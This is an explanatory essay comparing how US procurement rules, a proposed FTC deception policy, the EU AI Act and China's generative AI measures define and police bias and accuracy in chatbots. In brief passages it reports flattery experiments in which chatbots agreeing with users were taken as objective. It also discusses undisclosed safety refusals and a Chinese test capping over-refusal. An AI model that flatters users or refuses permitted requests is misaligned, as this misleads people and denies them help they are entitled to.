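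The clause is more precise about the consequences of failure. If the department finds a material failure, it can set a deadline for the vendor to fix the fault at the vendor's expense. After that, it can withhold payment, stop using the feature, record the failure for future contracts or end the current one. Vendors must recheck their models every year and give advance notice of material changes to safety policies or content moderation. A vendor with such a contract couldn't quietly make an overnight change like the one xAI made to Grok.

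### Buyer and regulator

A government has to set some standard for the models it buys, if only by choosing one over another. Arizona's election office would be responsible for what its chatbot told voters, so it would have to decide how many errors to accept. The three groups strongly oppose federal control of chatbots' answers, but they accept that the executive order may well be lawful as a rule for the government's own purchases. M-26-04 stays within the government's role as a buyer, since it does not cover how agencies regulate AI that other people use.

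The law also limits what the government can demand as a buyer or funder. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that organisations receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control what recipients said elsewhere. An agency could probably require a neutral chatbot for its own staff, but it would have a much weaker legal case for requiring the vendor to make its public chatbot neutral too.

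Federal purchases may still affect the public version. A company can cheaply write a separate system prompt for government customers, but training a separate model is expensive, so a company that had to retrain a model to satisfy an agency might sell the result to everyone.

Buying AI systems can also create a conflict of interest for governments. An election office could reasonably commission a chatbot to explain how to return a ballot, because state law determines the correct answers. It should be much more reluctant to commission one that compares candidates, since the official who runs the office may be one of them.

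Buying and regulating would no longer be separate if a government used one role to strengthen the other. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, note that a June 2026 proposal would put the neutrality principle into purchasing regulations. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to promise a neutral model. If another agency could then prosecute the company for breaking that promise to consumers, the government would be enforcing a promise it had required. They argue that breaking the promise shouldn't count as deceptive advertising, because the FTC's usual reason for assuming that a claim matters to consumers is that the company chose to advertise it.

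### The FTC's proposal

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that would reach chatbots the public uses. It enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the usual test for deception, which has three parts:

1. A company makes a claim, leaves something out or follows some practice.
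2. This is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.
3. The matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

The FTC has already applied this test to companies that claimed without good evidence that their AI could replace a lawyer or detect weapons. Steptoe observes that the new proposal extends the test from claims about a product to the way developers design and train a model.

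The FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer they can, so consumers expect an answer that serves their own request. A company that secretly steers its model towards another aim may mislead them. The FTC's example is a developer that tries to correct what it considers "historical injustices" by training a model to distort its answers to factual questions. A company would be liable whatever its motive, including profit. It could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a notice in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. The disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect.

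The FTC doesn't regard a hallucination as deception if it results from the limits of the technology, though a company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often its model hallucinates. The outdated deadline that models gave Arizona voters would therefore probably not count as deception, since nothing suggests that anyone steered the models towards it. A political lean that a model picked up from its training text probably wouldn't either. Testers can measure such a lean, but the FTC would need the company's internal records to tell whether a developer intended it.

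The evidence that consumers hold these expectations is thin. The FTC relies on a disputed figure that consumers accept chatbots' answers without checking facts over 90% of the time. Sayyed (2026), a former FTC official, replies in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that the figure might show that people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about a developer's aims. Sayyed adds that people may well expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

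### Colorado's law

The proposal came out of a dispute over state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the FTC to explain how federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter models' "truthful outputs". The order singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which required developers and their customers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and health care.

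That version never took effect. Colorado postponed it and then replaced it in 2026. According to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, the original rules had already been repealed when the FTC's proposal appeared. The replacement, due to take effect in January 2027, relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review for people affected by important decisions that automated systems help make. The FTC still objects because developers could be liable for discrimination that results from how customers use their products. It fears that developers will alter their systems' answers to avoid a disparate impact, which occurs when a rule applied to everyone disadvantages one group.

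The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. Whether it does depends on why the groups' results differ. Many models answer voting questions worse in Spanish than in English, and fixing that would reduce a disparity by making them more accurate. In the housing example, though, cutting Northside's false alarm rate to Southside's while keeping its flags equally reliable would have meant missing most of Northside's ineligible applicants.

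The FTC also argues that federal law overrides a state law that forces a company to deceive consumers. Sayyed thinks Colorado's law needn't conflict with federal law, because a company could adjust its model as Colorado required and tell consumers about the change. Arnold & Porter suggest one could reply that state laws like Colorado's might obstruct federal law by pressing companies to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. Courts would have to decide, and a policy statement doesn't bind them.

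When last updated at the end of August 2026, the FTC's entry in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, listed the policy as proposed, with no effective date. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC meant to use its existing powers.

### Objections to policing bias

Civil liberties groups and free-market think tanks, which often disagree about regulating business, both objected to the FTC's proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that a chatbot has no unaltered version for a developer to return to. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, true or false, and developers then choose which answers to reward. A single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but calling a whole model "accurate" makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate.

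This is a good objection to a general duty of accuracy, but a weaker one to a rule about particular acts of steering. For example, xAI could have compared Grok's answers with and without the instruction to ignore certain criticism of Musk and Trump. That comparison would not have required a perfectly neutral Grok.

The main constitutional objection relies on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Texas had barred large social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the views in them. It defended the law as a way to correct a bias against conservatives. The Court answered that it is not the government's job to decide "the right balance of private expression". It held that platforms exercise editorial judgment when they select and arrange posts, as newspapers do when they choose articles.

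The three groups ask what people would think if the FTC applied its policy to newspapers. Suppose a newspaper had implied that it aimed to report the truth, and the agency decided that it was putting ideology first. Few people would call it consumer protection if the newspaper then had to change its coverage or print a permanent warning that satisfied the agency.

However, Sayyed points out that the Court in *Moody* didn't decide whether a developer's choices in training a model count as protected speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a person with free speech rights has made an expressive choice when a language model selects which posts to remove. The ACLU (2026) argues that some uses of AI models are protected speech and others are not. A developer who writes instructions on how to present abortion seems to be making an editorial choice, but that is harder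 to say of a pattern nobody intended. This is awkward for the FTC, which would exempt unintended errors and pursue deliberate choices, even though deliberate choices have the better claim to protection.

Szóka and colleagues offer a precedent from 2004, when campaigners asked the FTC to investigate whether Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced", was deceptive. The chairman, Timothy Muris, declined, because the FTC couldn't have judged the slogan without judging the news. Szóka and colleagues think claims that a chatbot is "truth-seeking" or helpful are equally vague. The *Encyclopedia Americana* used similar language in 1922, when it promised readers a work without "prejudice or bias of any kind".

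They would leave users to compare chatbots and judge for themselves how biased they are. This is less convincing than the rest of their case, because many people in the flattery experiments mistook agreement for objectivity. But users' poor judgement doesn't show that the FTC would judge better.

Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, agree with the FTC that conflicting state laws are a problem. They count more than 1,800 pending state AI bills, and a company can't build a different model for every state. But they distinguish between a state that imposes an ideology on a model and a company that chooses one. They argue that to catch a company in a deception, the FTC would have to compare the company's declared ideology with its code and answers, then decide whether they matched. They expect future administrations to use that power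 against views they dislike.

The three groups illustrate the danger by imagining an FTC with different politics. It could call a model's treatment of climate science or vaccine safety a "suppression of accuracy" and demand changes. Conservatives who want protection from left-leaning developers would then face a regulator using the same rule against them.

The FTC's warnings about ideological steering are also one-sided, since they concern "equity", historical injustices and left-wing ideology. Yet the FTC exempts some refusals that companies make for safety or cybersecurity. Sayyed argues that a user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what they asked for, so a neutral rule would treat such refusals like ideological steering unless consumers expected one and not the other.

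### A narrower rule against hidden steering

The best defence of the proposal is that companies shouldn't be free to sell one thing and secretly supply another. Someone who asks a chatbot for a hotel doesn't expect it to favour one that paid its developer, and can't tell from the answer that it has. Even Szóka and colleagues accept that hiding such a financial interest may be deceptive. Supporters of the FTC can argue that hidden political interests should be treated the same way. They can also say that the FTC is enforcing the company's own claims about its product, not regulating its opinions.

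Szóka and colleagues describe a case in which a court drew a similar line. The FTC had sued Agora Financial, the publisher of a book on diabetes. In 2020, the judge declined to assess whether the book's medical theories had scientific support, but found two false statements in the advertising. One was that the book's programme had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it was entirely about diet. The judge could check that claim without deciding whether the programme worked.

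Sayyed suggests limiting the FTC's theory to claims of this kind. The FTC could check whether a model followed a stated rule, consulted the sources the company named or avoided data the company had promised to exclude. It would not judge the quality or viewpoint of advice, creative writing and opinions. The theory would apply whatever the hidden aim was, but only where evidence showed that consumers expected something different and cared about the difference.

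Suppose a company advertised that its chatbot didn't favour its owner's interests but had secretly told it to ignore criticism of the owner. The FTC could prove deception from the advertisement and the instruction, without deciding whether the criticism was fair. If the company had advertised only that its chatbot was "truth-seeking", the case would be much weaker. The narrower rule would therefore miss companies that made vague promises and might encourage others to make theirs vaguer. Anthropic and OpenAI publish unusually detailed accounts of how their models should behave, and they might publish less if every shortfall could lead to a lawsuit.

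Required disclosure could reduce that problem. The three groups think the Constitution may allow the government to require factual information, such as a standard model card or a commercial model's system prompt. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. A company can publish an existing prompt without saying anything about its ideology, whereas the FTC's proposal might make the company announce that it puts some political aim above accuracy. The groups don't think performance benchmarks are ready for mandatory disclosure, because reviews have found persistent flaws in how well they measure what they are meant to.

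Disclosure works only if it is complete. xAI published Grok's prompt, but that didn't reveal the old instructions that xAI later blamed for the antisemitic posts. A regulator would need the power to compare the published prompt with the one in use. The FTC would also need better evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts. According to Sayyed, its main support for that claim is one news report of an employee's remarks. The FTC could order companies to supply evidence before it adopted a policy.

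FDD supports the FTC's approach but wants it to cover foreign propaganda too. Under FDD's plan, a chatbot would have to tell users when an answer relied heavily on material from an adversarial government. No one would have to judge whether the material was true, but someone would still have to decide which governments count as adversaries, and that list might change after an election.

### Europe's rules on process

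The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates how companies develop, document and monitor AI, and has few rules on which opinions a chatbot may express. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

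These duties began on 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require changes. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An assessor with this authority wouldn't have to negotiate with OpenAI over which staff it could interview.

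Stricter rules cover high-risk uses, such as hiring, deciding who gets public benefits and trying to influence how people vote. Those rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Developers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's rights. They will also have to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare that level.

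In the Act, bias mostly means unequal treatment of people. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because its answer about a tax debate leans left. This keeps officials away from most political judgments, but a developer could meet every requirement and still sell a politically slanted chatbot. The Act also doesn't set a general error rate. "Appropriate" accuracy for a benefits system might mean 95% or 99.9%, and companies, standards bodies and regulators have to work out which.

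The Act does deal with content to some extent. Its preamble lists harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content among the risks that powerful models may pose. If the European Commission told a developer to reduce such a risk before an election, its officials would have to decide which content was false and how much harm it did. They would face some of the same objections as the FTC.

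### China's rules on content

China's government directly regulates the opinions AI services can express. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Alongside this political censorship, the measures require providers to prevent discrimination and make their answers more accurate.

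Of the governments compared here, China's has set the most exact thresholds. A technical standard from 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, tells providers how to test their models:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers across a wide range of risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
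| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test limits refusals on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a provider has to produce acceptable answers rather than refuse to discuss them altogether. The American purchasing rules lack this kind of precision, and the limit on refusals addresses a weakness in many Western tests. But precise measurement doesn't make a standard fair. A model could pass every test by reliably giving the government's version of events, and effective tests would then make it harder for users to get an independent account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings.

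A government can also influence chatbots it doesn't regulate. FDD cites a 2026 study in *Nature* on how state control of the media affects language models, and reports that countries with little press freedom are described more favourably in models' answers. State media publish a great deal, often for free, so models learn from them and search tools find them. Banning government standards for chatbots wouldn't remove this influence, and an American developer might have to correct for it even without any order from Beijing.

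### When officials define bias for their own ends

Suppose an official wanted chatbots to treat criticism of the government as bias. The official's success would depend on who could refuse the demand and whether a court could intervene.

| System | What officials mainly judge | Whom it binds | Main check on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal purchases | Truthfulness and neutrality of models they buy | Vendors that want federal contracts | Vendors can refuse; courts can hear disputes |
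| FTC proposal | Whether hidden steering deceives consumers | Companies that market AI to the public | Courts and the First Amendment |
| EU AI Act | Documentation, testing and risk | Companies that offer AI in the EU | Published duties and review by EU courts |
| China's measures | Political acceptability, as well as accuracy and safety | Public services in mainland China | Little independent review |

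An official could claim that a chatbot's critical answers broke the neutrality clause in a federal contract, then threaten to withhold payment. The Energy Department's clause would require a reasonable finding, and the vendor could dispute it. The vendor could also give up the contract and keep selling its ordinary chatbot to everyone else, but if the contract were large, it might prefer to change the answers. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, so officials would have to review it. The next president could also keep the same wording but choose different examples of dogma.

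The FTC would find it harder to win such a case, because a court could reject its definition of bias and would have to consider *Moody*. But the FTC might not need to win, because an investigation is expensive and a company might soften its chatbot's criticism to avoid one. The three groups compare the proposal with a 1963 Supreme Court case in which a Rhode Island commission warned booksellers' suppliers about books it considered objectionable. The commission couldn't ban a book itself, but the suppliers withdrew books anyway, and the Court ruled against the commission.

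The FTC has also lost an internal safeguard. Congress gave it five seats and barred any party from holding more than three, so that members of another party could object. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025. The FTC approved the proposal 2–0, with no Democrat taking part. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the final policy would advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI.

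In Europe, the official would have to present the criticism as a risk that the Act covers, then defend that claim if the company went to court. No single national government controls the European Commission, although it both investigates companies and fines them. An official would have fewer ways to misuse the Act than a neutrality rule, because regulators can check compliance with most of the Act's duties without reading political answers. An official who tried would probably rely on the Act's vague references to democracy and false content.

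In China, the official wouldn't have to misuse the rules, because one purpose of the rules is to control criticism of the state. A provider there can't rely on an independent court or a change of government to restore what the authorities made it remove.

People who are drawn to a rule could ask whether they would still want it if their opponents enforced it. Liberals and conservatives could both accept a rule against AI systems giving wrong ballot deadlines, because the deadline is the same whoever runs the agency. Many could also accept a ban on secretly breaking a specific promise to users. A ban on "ideological dogmas" is much riskier, because each new administration could decide which beliefs were dogmas.
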